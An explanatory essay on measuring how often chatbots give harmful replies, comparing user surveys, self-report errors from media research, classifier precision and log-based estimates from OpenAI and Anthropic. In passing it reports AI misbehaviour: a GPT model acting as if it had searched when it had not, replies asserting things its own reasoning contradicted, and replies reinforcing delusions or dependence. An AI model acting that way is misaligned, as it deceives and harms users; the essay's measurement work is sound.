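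Neither the abstract nor the university's account gives a recall period, so the 47.1% is best read as covering an unknown period rather than a month or a year.

The recruitment method is also uncertain. The abstract describes an anonymous online survey of a nationally representative sample but doesn't name a panel, and researchers sometimes call an opt-in sample "nationally representative" if it matches the population on age, sex and race. The fieldwork probably took place in May 2025. *How to Prevent Cyberbullying with Technology* gives that date for a Cyberbullying Research Center survey of 3,466 students aged 13 to 17. Hinduja and Patchin direct the center, and the identical sample size suggests that it was the same survey.

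If so, the answers on cyberbullying give some reason for caution. According to Swif's *Cyber Bullying Statistics for 2026* (2026), 33% of those students reported cyberbullying in the previous 30 days. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that 16% of high school students had experienced electronic bullying in the past year. The two surveys covered different ages and may have defined bullying differently. Still, one would expect the monthly figure to be lower than the yearly one, and it was about twice as high.

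### Why boys and 13-year-olds reported more

Hinduja and Patchin found that 13-year-olds reported more harm than older teenagers in several categories, including encouragement towards self-harm. Boys, white teenagers and heterosexual teenagers also tended to report more. The researchers called the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive, because earlier studies had found more online risk among LGBTQ+ youth.

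Some of these differences may be real. Boys were more likely to have used chatbots and to report using them for each purpose in the survey, including friendship and romance, so they may have had more conversations in which something could go wrong. That explanation works less well for 13-year-olds, since use did not differ meaningfully by age. Neuroscience News suggests that younger teenagers trust chatbots more, which could make them easier to influence but should also make them less likely to notice manipulation and report it.

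The 2026 Common Sense survey does not show the same age pattern. The share who had seen something inappropriate was 16% at ages 9 to 12, 13% at ages 13 to 15 and 21% at ages 16 to 17. This does not support the idea that the youngest teenagers are the most exposed, although the survey asked a different question and grouping ages 13 to 15 could hide a spike at exactly 13.

Respondents may also answer carelessly or as a joke. In Add Health, a large study of American adolescents that began in the 1990s, almost none of the teenagers who reported having an artificial limb on a school questionnaire turned out to have one when interviewers visited them at home. Adults do this too, especially in opt-in surveys. In 2022, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 told Pew they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

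Teenagers who answer as a joke often claim an unusual identity as well as unusual experiences, which makes minorities look worse off than they are. That would have raised the figures for LGBTQ+ teenagers, but in this survey heterosexual teenagers reported more harm. Respondents who rushed through and clicked the first answer every time might explain this pattern better, because the first options on many questionnaires are 13, male, white and heterosexual, the groups that reported the most harm here. This is only a guess, but Hinduja and Patchin could test it by checking the order of the options and how long each respondent took.

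The published figures limit how much carelessness can explain. If careless respondents said yes equally often to every item, they could have added at most 9 percentage points to each, because the lowest figure Gallagher gives is 9%, for biased replies. At least 4 of the 13 percentage points for suicidal messages would then have another source, though careless answers could account for the other 9.

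The survey by Lee and colleagues seems to have had much less of this problem. Only 0.6% of email users blamed email for disrupted sleep, compared with 42.8% of TikTok users who blamed TikTok, so very few respondents can have been saying yes to everything. A chatbot survey should include a similar question to which hardly anyone could truthfully answer yes, such as whether they have used a chatbot that doesn't exist.

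Standard quality checks catch only the most obvious cases. Robb and Mann report that 11 interviews were removed because the respondent skipped at least half the questions, finished in under a third of the median time or gave the same answer throughout every grid. SSRS removed 10 from the 2026 survey, only two of them for speed. A teenager who reads each question and invents an amusing answer would pass all of these checks. Asking respondents to describe in their own words what the chatbot said would probably expose more such respondents. Randomizing the order of the answer options would at least keep people who click the first option from all ending up in the same groups.

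### Why complaints can't replace a survey

AI companies already receive complaints and thumbs-down clicks, and users post examples of bad replies on forums. None of these comes from a known group of people who were all asked the same question. Suppose a company receives 2,000 complaints about dangerous advice in a month. There were 200,000 affected users if one in 100 complains, but 20 million if only one in 10,000 does. The company can't tell from the complaints alone which figure is closer.

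Dividing complaints by the number of users doesn't show what share of users were affected, because the result also depends on what share of affected people complain. That second share can change quickly. A news story about a chatbot and a suicide may double the number of complaints in a week, and moving the complaint button to a submenu could halve it, even if the replies users get stay the same.

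Another problem with thumbs-down clicks is that people click for many reasons, including a slow answer or a correct refusal. Users also like some harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to Claude conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or judgments, so a company that relied on ratings could mistake some very harmful replies for good ones.

Complaints are still useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had thought to ask about. Reading a few hundred of them before writing the questionnaire will probably improve it.

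## How far memory and reporting distort the answers

Surveys have put television news viewing at eight times the metered figure for some age groups, while viewing diaries have captured little more than half the audience of some programmes. Surveys that ask chatbot users what they remember will probably also overcount in some cases and undercount in others.

Survey researchers divide answering a question about past behaviour into five steps, set out in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (Prior, 2009). A respondent has to understand the question, recall the relevant events, estimate how often they happened, match that estimate to an answer option, and decide whether to report it truthfully. Each step can fail, and different failures can push the result in different directions.

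### News viewers who reported three times too much

In 2000 the National Annenberg Election Survey asked a new random sample of American adults each day how many days in the past week they had watched national network news on television. Prior compared their answers with data from Nielsen's people meters in about 5,000 households, treating a respondent who reported two days as having a 2-in-7 chance of watching on any given day. The survey answers implied that 85 to 110 million people watched each day for most of the year, while Nielsen's figure for an average weekday was 30 to 35 million.

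Meters make errors too, for example when viewers forget to press their button, but this doesn't explain the gap. In households with only one resident, where the meters needed no button, the survey figure was still 2.6 times as high as Nielsen's. Unclear wording doesn't explain the gap either. The Annenberg question mentioned Fox News, which may have led some cable viewers to say yes, but respondents to another election survey that didn't mention Fox News reported about as many days.

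Younger adults exaggerated their viewing much more than older adults did. About 35% of adults aged 18 to 34 reported watching, but Nielsen found that fewer than 5% of them watched on an average weekday, so the survey overstated their viewing more than eightfold. It overstated viewing among people aged 55 and over about twofold. Prior concludes that someone over 55 who reports watching news on three days has most likely watched more of it than someone under 35 who reports five days.

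The two sources agreed more closely on trends. Both showed the audience growing by almost a quarter between late summer and the November election, although Nielsen's figures fell more steeply over the year as a whole.

In *Improving Media Effects Research through Better Measurement of News Exposure*, a second paper from 2009, Prior used experiments inside two representative surveys to look for the cause of the inflated answers. The experiments gave no sign that people were trying to look well informed or rushing through the questions. Respondents couldn't remember every newscast, so they guessed from what they knew about themselves, and the guesses were too high. For example, someone who finds politics interesting may conclude that they must watch more often than they can remember.

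Prior recommends telling respondents how often people in general watch the news and encouraging them to compare themselves with others. This would be a bad idea in a survey on chatbot harm, because nobody yet knows how often people in general encounter it, and any number in the question would probably pull the answers towards it.

### Diaries that missed a fifth of daytime viewing

Television diaries mostly understated viewing. In *Adjusting Diary Ratings for Misreporting*, Magidson (1987) divided the ratings from diary households by those from metered households, using Nielsen data from five American cities. A ratio below 1 means the diary households reported less viewing than the meters recorded.

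| Type of viewing | Daytime | Prime time |
|---|---|---|
| All viewing | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Stations affiliated with a network | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Independent stations | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Soap operas | 0.97 | No figure |
| Films | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Thursday, the diary's first day | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Saturday | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The Association of Independent Television Stations commissioned this study, and its members stood to benefit from the finding that diaries undercounted their audiences. But the undercount appeared in all five cities. Magidson ruled out the fact that most independent stations broadcast on UHF as the cause, and couldn't find another explanation.

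Habit plausibly explains at least part of the pattern. A regular viewer of a daytime soap opera knows what they watched at two o'clock on Tuesday without remembering that particular Tuesday, while a film on an unfamiliar channel is easier to forget.

Diary keepers also got tired. The daytime ratio fell from 0.92 on the first day to 0.78 on the last, with a weekend dip that Magidson thought might come from people's different routines. A chatbot diary would probably lose entries in a similar way, so researchers should compare the number of reports on the first and last days before averaging the whole week.

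Some of the difference may not come from memory, because the diaries and the meters were in different households. Among households with a video recorder, those with diaries reported 11% more prime-time viewing than meters recorded in the others. Magidson warned that differences between types of household could come from the way Nielsen weighted the two samples.

Many cities had no meters, so Magidson built a model to correct their diaries. It multiplied each diary rating by a factor that depended on the day, the time, the type of station and programme, household size and whether the household had a video recorder. Magidson estimated the factors in the five original cities and then tried them in eight more. Across all 13, the average rating was 4.19% of households from the diaries, 4.93% from the meters and 5.01% from the corrected diaries.

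The average for the eight new cities is a fairer test, because the model had not used their data. Weighted by the number of ratings in each city, the average is 4.45 for the diaries, 5.19 for the meters and 5.30 for the corrected diaries. The correction removed most of the error in the average but did much less for individual programmes, where the share of ratings within one point of the meter rose only from 50% to 58%.

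The correction also made one city's estimate worse. Philadelphia's diary keepers were unusually accurate, averaging 4.61 against 4.93 on the meters, and the correction raised their figure to 5.52. Applying error rates from a survey of American adults to French teenagers would carry the same risk. The model also did not generally improve ratings of 10 or more, so a correction that works for small audiences may not suit large ones.

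### What radio listeners left out

Radio diaries seem to have overstated how long people listened and understated how many stations they heard. When Arbitron switched Philadelphia from paper diaries to portable meters in 2007, recorded average weekly listening fell from 20 hours to 12.5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Phila. dial-flippers churn radio ratings* (2007). But the number of stations recorded per person rose from two or three to five or six, and the number of stations with a weekly audience of more than a million rose from one to nine.

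The fall in hours is less certain than the rise in stations, because the diary figures came from the previous autumn and the two methods had given similar totals in earlier results from Philadelphia. *21st century measurement of 21st century media* reports that the meters nevertheless picked up twice as many stations and three times as many separate episodes of listening. The trade site radioinfo reports that meters recorded an average of 5.7 stations and diaries 2.9, and that the diaries missed half of the occasions when someone tuned in.

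People remembered their listening best when it was most routine. MediaPost's *People Meters Catch Double Play* reports that in the morning rush hour, meters recorded 1.6 stations per listener and diaries recorded 1.7. After 7 p.m., meters recorded 3.1 and diaries 1.5. Radio World reported that listeners' second and third favourite stations gained the most from the meters. egta, a trade association for sellers of television and radio advertising, explains that people tend to overestimate the time they spend with their favourite stations and leave out what they hear on a bus or in someone else's car.

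A meter counts a song playing on the bus as listening, but a diary keeper may reasonably leave it out. Purdye and Pellegrini (2005), in *Station to station*, found that the definition of listening was the main reason for the gap between the two methods. The diaries and meters also attracted different kinds of people, but that explained relatively little of the gap. Much of it therefore arose when people interpreted the question, the first step in answering, and better memory wouldn't have removed that part.

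Radio diary keepers reported their total listening time roughly correctly but left out about half the stations they had heard. The reach of harmful outputs is more like the number of stations than the number of hours, because it depends on whether a user encountered an output at all. Chatbot users may likewise estimate their ChatGPT use well but fail to report many of the outputs they saw.

### Events remembered in the wrong week

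*Telescoping* is misremembering when an event happened. Someone who got an alarming reply five weeks ago may remember it as more recent and wrongly report it when asked about the past four weeks. People also remember events as older than they are, which removes some true cases from the count.

Telescoping, in which respondents mistakenly place an earlier event inside the recall period, causes a larger relative error when the period is short. Suppose that a different 1% of users receive a harmful output each week, and that a fifth of those who received one in the three weeks before the recall period report it as falling inside. This adds 0.6 percentage points whatever the length of the period. A question about the past seven days then gives 1.6% instead of 1%, an error of 60%, while a question about the past four weeks gives 4.6% instead of 4%, an error of 15%.

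The choice of period is therefore a compromise between forgetting and misdating. When the output is hard to forget, misdating is a further reason to ask about a month or more. Asking whether something *ever* happened avoids misdating but gives no monthly figure.

Chatbot surveys have an advantage over most surveys because many users can look up the date of a harmful output in their chat history. In a panel, researchers can also ask the same people every month and remove anything they reported the month before.

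### Self-reports and logs of phone use

Researchers have compared self-reports with logs much more often for phones and social media than for AI. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 106 statistical results from 47 studies. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement about who uses more and who uses less. Self-reports therefore accounted for only about 14% of the differences between people in logged use (0.38 squared).

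The averages were little better. The average report fell within 5% of the average log in only three of 49 comparisons. People overreported in 23 of the others and underreported in 23. The pooled estimate was that reports were 21% too high, with an uncertainty range from 6% too low to 54% too high. A standard correction for exaggeration can't fix a survey when the direction of the error is this unpredictable.

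Asking about a more recent period may make reports more accurate. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 adolescents' reports with data from an app that tracked their phones. The app recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media. The adolescents reported an average of 1.44 hours when asked about the past year, and 1.63 when asked just after the tracking. Knowing about the app may have made them pay more attention, and large individual errors can cancel out to produce a nearly perfect average.

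Errors that differ between groups don't cancel out when researchers compare those groups. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students estimated that they spent an average of 146 minutes a day on social media, but their logs showed 102. Women overestimated by more than men did, so the gap between women's and men's use grew from 23 minutes a day in the logs, where women's use was already higher, to 59 minutes in the self-reports. A survey that finds more chatbot harm among boys than girls could be wrong for the same reason.

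### Self-reports and logs of AI use

The evidence for AI is newer, and most of the samples are small. Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 university students and 455 members of the public. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) reports that how often the public sample said they used AI correlated only moderately with their actual visits to AI websites. AI sites made up 1% of the students' website visits and 0.44% of the public's.

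Those percentages are a poor measure of the number of conversations, because one visit to ChatGPT can last an hour. The histories also came only from the Chrome browser and left out mobile apps, so someone who used ChatGPT mainly on a phone would seem to have overreported even if their answer was right.

*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, compared the survey answers of 24 people who had agreed to donate data with 24 donated ChatGPT conversation histories, without linking answers to individual histories. The two sources roughly agreed on how many times a day people used ChatGPT and for how long.

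The survey and the logs differed on what people typed and why. The share of people whose typical prompt was a paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs, which contained far more one-line prompts. The logs also showed a median of four kinds of task per person, compared with two in the survey, and coding and translation were among the most underreported. With groups this small, the exact figures could easily be off, but the pattern resembles the radio results, in which people reported roughly the right total and about half the variety.

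In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people to rank the ways they used AI for personal questions, then had a language model classify 140,834 messages the same people had sent since December 2022. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. Random guessing among the eight categories would have got about six or seven right.

The errors were systematic. People ranked asking the AI to make a decision fourth among their uses, but it was the most common use in their messages. They ranked using it to think through a moral question second, but it was second to last in the messages. People may have been describing how they would like to use AI. The model that classified their messages may also have applied the categories differently than they did, but 51 of the 52 people accepted the analysis as accurate when they saw it.

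People also underestimate their future use. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion (2026)* predicted that they would use AI on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. Forgetting can't explain this error, since the tasks hadn't happened yet. It suggests that people misjudge their own habits, which could also distort their estimates of past use.

The AI study closest to the problem of rare events is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to complete studies. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. The researchers also obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 other workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. In those records, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least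 one study, but it had helped with only 1% of the studies they submitted.

The two groups are not directly comparable, because only about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT every week. But if 68% of that 63% had used it on a study, the true figure for the whole survey sample would be at least 43%, about four times what people reported. The gap could be smaller, because the workers in the logs had submitted an average of more than 1,700 studies each, and a single mistake by the classifier was enough to count someone as having used AI.

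Respondents might deny using AI because some studies forbid it, so the researchers tested for this with a list experiment. They showed people several statements and asked only how many were true, so nobody had to admit to any particular one. Only some respondents had a statement about using AI in their list, and the difference in average count between the two groups gives the share for whom it was true. The result was 14%, not significantly different from the 11% who admitted using AI when asked directly.

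It seems more likely that many people had forgotten, or didn't think a brief question to ChatGPT counted as help. In 40% of the studies where ChatGPT had helped, the worker had exchanged only one message with it. A single bad answer in a week of chatbot use would be just as easy to forget.

Even when people remember their exposures correctly, the answer options may not let them report the number. In *When Should I Trust This (2026)*, 81% of respondents said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days, including 34% who answered "sometimes" and 27% who answered "rarely". A programmer who noticed five errors in 500 replies might choose "rarely", while someone who noticed two in ten replies might choose "sometimes", even though the programmer noticed more errors.

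### When almost nobody is exposed

Forgetting lowers the reported figure and false reports raise it. Which effect is larger depends on how many people were really exposed. *Sensitivity* is the share of exposed users who say yes to the survey question, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of unexposed users who also say yes. The share of all respondents who say yes is then:

apparent share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

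If 500 of 100,000 surveyed users (0.5%) received the harmful output in question, aYes/No question with a sensitivity of 60% would lead 300 of them to report it. With a false-positive rate of 2%, 1,990 of the 99,500 users who never received it would also report it. The total would be 2,290 reported encounters, or 2.3% of users, which is more than four times the true share, and only 13% of the users who reported an encounter would have had one.

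The same survey question can produce very different errors for different outputs, as the table shows for a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| True share exposed | Share who say yes | Share of those saying yes who were exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 2.3% | 13% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 61% |
| 30% | 19.4% | 93% |

The two errors cancel out when around 5% of users have had the experience being asked about. Above that rate, the survey misses more people than it wrongly adds, and below it, false reports outnumber missed cases. The same survey could therefore understate how many users get wrong answers and greatly overstate how many are encouraged to hurt themselves.

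Rearranging the formula gives the true share from the reported one:

true share = (apparent share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, that is (2.29% − 2%) / (60% − 2%) = 0.5%. The correction subtracts almost all of the 2.29%, so a small error in the false-positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If a researcher thinks the rate is 1.5%, the estimate becomes 1.4%, nearly three times the correct figure, and if they think it is 2.5%, the estimate is negative.

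Random sampling error adds to this uncertainty. With a simple random sample of 2,605 users, as many as in Pew's February survey, the margin of error on the reported share would be about 0.6 percentage points, and the correction would increase it to 1.0. The researcher would have to report 0.5% plus or minus 1.0 percentage points, a range that includes zero.

Changes over time are also hard to detect. If the true share doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the reported share would rise only from 2.3% to 2.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need about 44,000 users in each of two surveys. Prior found that surveys followed the trend in news viewing, but this is weak evidence that they would do so here, because millions of people really were watching the news.

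The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same. For every percentage point that the news audience grew in Nielsen's data, it grew by about 1.7 points in the survey. Constant error rates can produce a rise of at most one point. People may have overestimated their viewing more as the election approached. Heavy press coverage of chatbot harm could also increase false reports, so a survey would show a rise in harm even if the chatbots had not changed.

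### Measuring false reports with invented events

One way to estimate the false-positive rate is to ask about something that never happened. Allcott and Gentzkow did this after the 2016 US presidential election, when they studied how many people had seen false news stories. About 15% of their respondents recalled seeing each of 14 major false headlines that had circulated, but about 14% recalled headlines that the researchers had made up.

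Almost all the apparent exposure could therefore have been false. If people who had seen a real headline remembered it 60% of the time, the formula gives a true share of (15% − 14%) / (60% − 14%), or about 2%. This estimate is uncertain because the 15% and 14% are rounded and the invented headlines may have sounded more or less familiar than the real ones.

A false-positive rate of 14% is seven times the 2% in the example above. Political headlines resemble one another, so people can easily think they have seen one before. They should be less likely to falsely remember a chatbot telling them to stop taking their medicine. Still, 2% may be too low for opt-in samples like Pew's, in which some respondents claimed to be submarine operators.

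Invented events are harder to use with chatbots than with headlines. A researcher can check that a headline never circulated but can't be sure that no chatbot ever gave a particular reply. Asking about a nonexistent chatbot avoids this problem, but it mainly catches careless or joking respondents. It misses people who misdate a real event or misunderstand what counts as harmful.

### From everyday habits to alarming replies

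None of these comparisons tested whether people accurately report harmful replies from a chatbot, so applying them here involves some guesswork. The arithmetic of false positives applies to any rare event. Young people overreported their news use more than old people did, and women overreported their social media use more than men did. Errors in reporting chatbot replies probably also vary between groups, so comparisons between groups need the same caution here.

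Prior's factor of three should not carry over, because it came from people who estimated a routine they could not remember in detail, and very few users receive encouragement to harm themselves as part of a routine. But someone who uses a chatbot for hours a day and has read about its dangers might assume that they must have seen something harmful. This is conjecture, and an experiment could test it by showing some respondents a news story about these dangers before asking what they had seen.

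The forgetting seen in the radio diaries and the Prolific study probably applies to minor harms, such as a wrong date or a made-up quotation. Alarming replies should be easier to remember, but that is also an assumption. People may also be most likely to misdate memorable events, in which case sensitivity and the false-positive rate would both be high.

There is less reason to be confident that people answer honestly. Prior and Sehgal and colleagues found little sign that people were hiding the truth, but they asked about watching the news and getting help with a paid survey, which are not very embarrassing to admit. A teenager may be much less willing to report a sexual conversation with a chatbot. A list experiment could measure this reluctance for common experiences but would be far too imprecise for rare ones. The one in the Prolific study had a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage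 points, even with nearly 2,000 respondents.

Checking the positive answers is more practical. In a survey of 2,605 users, a reported share of 2.3% is about 60 people, few enough to interview individually. Researchers could ask each person to find the reply in their chat history and share it. If this eliminated 90% of the false reports and none of the true ones, the reported share would fall from 2.3% to 0.5%, and about 60% of the remaining cases would be real. Some people will have deleted the conversation or will refuse to show it, so researchers should count those cases separately instead of treating them as false. The follow-up also can't identify the 40% of exposed users who answered no.

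## Counting from the operator's logs

A company that stores its users' conversations can find harmful outputs that the users forgot or never recognized. Its logs also contain the replies that users actually received, whereas a test that puts each question to a model once can miss harmful ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that such replies may appear only after thousands of attempts.

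Estimating the number of users affected takes seven steps:

1. Write a definition of the harmful output that different people can apply and mostly agree on.
2. Draw a random sample of conversations, or of users, from the period.
3. Run a classifier over the sample.
4. Have people label some of the conversations that the classifier flagged and some that it didn't.
5. Use the labels to correct the classifier's count.
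6. Group the harmful conversations by user.
7. Give an interval that covers labelling and classifier errors as well as sampling error.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates from their logs, and each estimate skips at least one of these steps or doesn't describe it.

### Choosing a definition and a classifier

A company can't write a definition in advance for a kind of failure nobody has thought of. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked for such surprises by running an automated audit on about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They assumed the audit would detect a new kind of failure if it appeared at least ten times, so they could only rule out new failures more common than about 1 in 35,000.

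Even for a familiar kind of harm, the measured rate depends on the classifier. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations with several companies' chatbots, reports that between 3.0% and 5.8% of conversations contained a toxic AI reply, depending on the detection method. Toxicity here includes rude comments, so these percentages are little help in estimating how common dangerous replies are. But the choice of detector nearly doubled the measured rate of toxicity, and it could easily do the same for a subtler harm, such as encouraging a delusion.

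### Why most flags can be false alarms

A classifier usually gives each conversation a score, and the company flags conversations that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold raises *recall* (another name for sensitivity) but usually lowers *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. When harmful conversations are rare, precision can fall quickly, for the same reason that false reports can outnumber real ones in a survey.

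The table shows three thresholds for an imaginary classifier, in a month when 50,000 of 100 million conversations are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 (10%) | 2,000 (0.002%) | 7,000 | 71% |
| Medium | 20,000 (40%) | 80,000 (0.08%) | 100,000 | 20% |
| Low | 40,000 (80%) | 1,000,000 (1%) | 1,040,000 | 4% |

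A company that simply counted flags could report 7,000, 100,000 or 1.04 million, although the true number is 50,000 in every row. At the low threshold, people would have to read about 26 flagged conversations to find each harmful one.

Real classifiers can do much worse than this. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku labelled 1.25 million news-site comments that people had already rated. It caught 65% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest, flagging 22% of all comments. The correction used for survey answers gives a true share of about 7.5%, so the raw count was about three times the true number, and only about one flag in five was correct. If a harmful output appeared in one conversation in 2,000, the same error rates would make only about one flag in 580 correct.

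OpenAI doesn't publish the precision or recall of the classifiers behind its mental health estimates, or say whether it corrected the estimates for classifier errors.

### Labelling the conversations that the classifier missed

To correct a count, labellers need to read conversations from both the flagged and the unflagged group. Sampling each group separately is called *stratified sampling*. It lets them read a large share of the small flagged group, where most of what they read is relevant. The total is then:

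harmful conversations = flagged × share harmful among flagged + unflagged × share harmful among unflagged

At the medium threshold, the classifier flags 0.1% of the 100 million conversations, or 100,000. Suppose labellers read 1,000 of these and find 20% harmful. That gives 20,000 harmful conversations, with a margin of error of about 2,500. They also read 3,000 of the 99.9 million unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones.

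The classifier may still have missed some harmful conversations. If a share p of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 3,000 labels, the 95% upper limit on p is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is about 100,000 of the 99.9 million unflagged conversations. The labels are therefore compatible with a total of about 20,000 to 120,000 harmful conversations.

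In the table's example, the classifier missed 30,000 harmful conversations at this threshold. Labellers who read 3,000 unflagged conversations would still have a 41% chance of finding none of the harmful ones.

Almost all of the uncertainty is in the unflagged group, so reading more flagged conversations would hardly reduce it. To bring the upper limit on missed cases down to 10,000, labellers would have to read 30,000 unflagged conversations without finding a harmful one, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. If they found one harmful conversation among the original 3,000, the estimated total would rise from 20,000 to about 53,000.

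AI companies can grade larger samples if a model reads the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, graded about 100,000 conversations per model this way. They note that an output with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size, which follows from the rule of three. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of a similar method at about one in 200,000 messages. Companies still need human labels, because the model's false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

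A company can also sample more heavily where it expects harm and correct its estimate for the uneven sampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest for very rare failures. In the example, labellers could treat the million conversations that scored just below the threshold as a third group. Most of the missed cases are probably there, so a sample would turn up some and the labellers could estimate the number reasonably well. The remaining 98.9 million conversations would still need their own sample, and the rule of three would apply there too.

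Testing the classifier on conversations that the company already knows are harmful, for example from complaints, takes less work. If the classifier catches 40 out of 100, the 20,000 confirmed cases imply a total of 50,000. This works only if the known cases resemble the unknown ones. People tend to complain about replies that alarmed them, and the classifier may be worse at detecting harmful replies that users liked.

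### Mistakes by the human labellers

Human labellers also make mistakes, and these distort the estimate most in the unflagged group. If labellers wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they would on average produce three false cases among the 3,000, which would add 100,000 false cases to the estimated total.

The 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians roughly indicates how accurate experts are on hard cases. If each clinician errs independently and equally often in both directions, that agreement implies that each is right 82% to 87% of the time. Three clinicians who are each right 85% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 94% of the time. A request for a recipe should cause far less disagreement than a conversation about suicide. Still, at least one other person should check any harmful conversation found in the unflagged sample, since each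 one represents about 33,000 others.

Privacy makes it harder to get human labels for a random sample. Sharma and colleagues analysed ordinary Claude conversations with a tool that gave them classifications and summaries instead of the text. For human labels, they used conversations that users had sent to Anthropic by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People tend to click when a reply is unusually good or bad, so a classifier may make different errors on these conversations than on ordinary ones.

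### What OpenAI's 2025 figures count

The table shows OpenAI's estimates from October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* converts the first two user shares into just under 600,000 and about 1.2 million people. Adding the rows would count some people twice, because one user can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

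The share of users and the share of messages together give a rough idea of how often the signs recur. If the average user sent 20 messages a week, a user with possible signs of psychosis or mania would have sent an average of about three messages that showed them.

All of these figures describe users, not replies. For replies that fell short of its standards, OpenAI gave only reductions from the August 2025 version of GPT-5, of about 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

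### How often ChatGPT gives a bad reply

OpenAI published actual rates of bad replies in June 2026. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could forecast a new model's failures by having it answer old conversations before its release. To check the forecasts, they used another model to grade replies that GPT-5.4 Thinking gave to real users between 12 and 26 March 2026. The table shows five of the 20 categories.

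| Kind of reply | Number per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot | 32.1 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 |
| Presenting information as true when the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise | 322.3 |

This is much closer to a count of harmful outputs. A service that sent a billion replies a day at the first of these rates would give unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 37,000 of them.

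The lowest rates are based on very few cases. In a sample of 700,000, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is about 26 replies, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. The grader's mistakes could matter more. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000, 14 of the 26 would be false alarms. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for other safety reports, but the published rates are not corrected for the graders' mistakes.

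Dividing OpenAI's 2026 figures by its 2025 figures does not give a real failure rate, because the data come from different models and different months. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 10 of every 100,000 messages in 2025, and replies that reinforced such beliefs made up 5.2 of every 100,000 in 2026. The division would suggest that ChatGPT mishandled half of these messages, and the same calculation for suicide gives about 7%. The definitions also differ, since a reply that encouraged a mild delusion could count in 2026 even if the user's message would not have counted as a possible emergency in 2025.

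For the typical category, the rates also varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of the weekly variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the system's instructions, but a company that samples only one week should be careful about applying the result to a whole year.

Researchers outside the company can get a rougher estimate from public data. Sheahan and Carroll had OpenAI's models answer conversations from WildChat, a collection that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They then compared the failure rates with those in private ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates, but were much less accurate for failures linked to tools and long tasks, which hardly appear in WildChat.

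### How reliable is one in 1,300?

Sharma and colleagues estimated that about one in 1,300 Claude conversations has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This estimate concerns what the AI wrote. The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated about 1,140 of these as having severe potential, or 0.076% of the original sample.

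With that many cases, sampling error is only about 6% in either direction. Errors by the two models could be much larger.

To test the small model, Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. The small model discarded about 12% of the conversations in which the larger one found moderate or severe potential for harm. If it also discarded 12% of the severe cases of reality distortion in ordinary traffic, the estimate would rise from one in 1,300 to about one in 1,160. The small model was also supposed to remove conversations in which the user had malicious intent. That makes sense in a study of whether users lose control over their beliefs and decisions, but a count of all harmful outputs would have to include these conversations.

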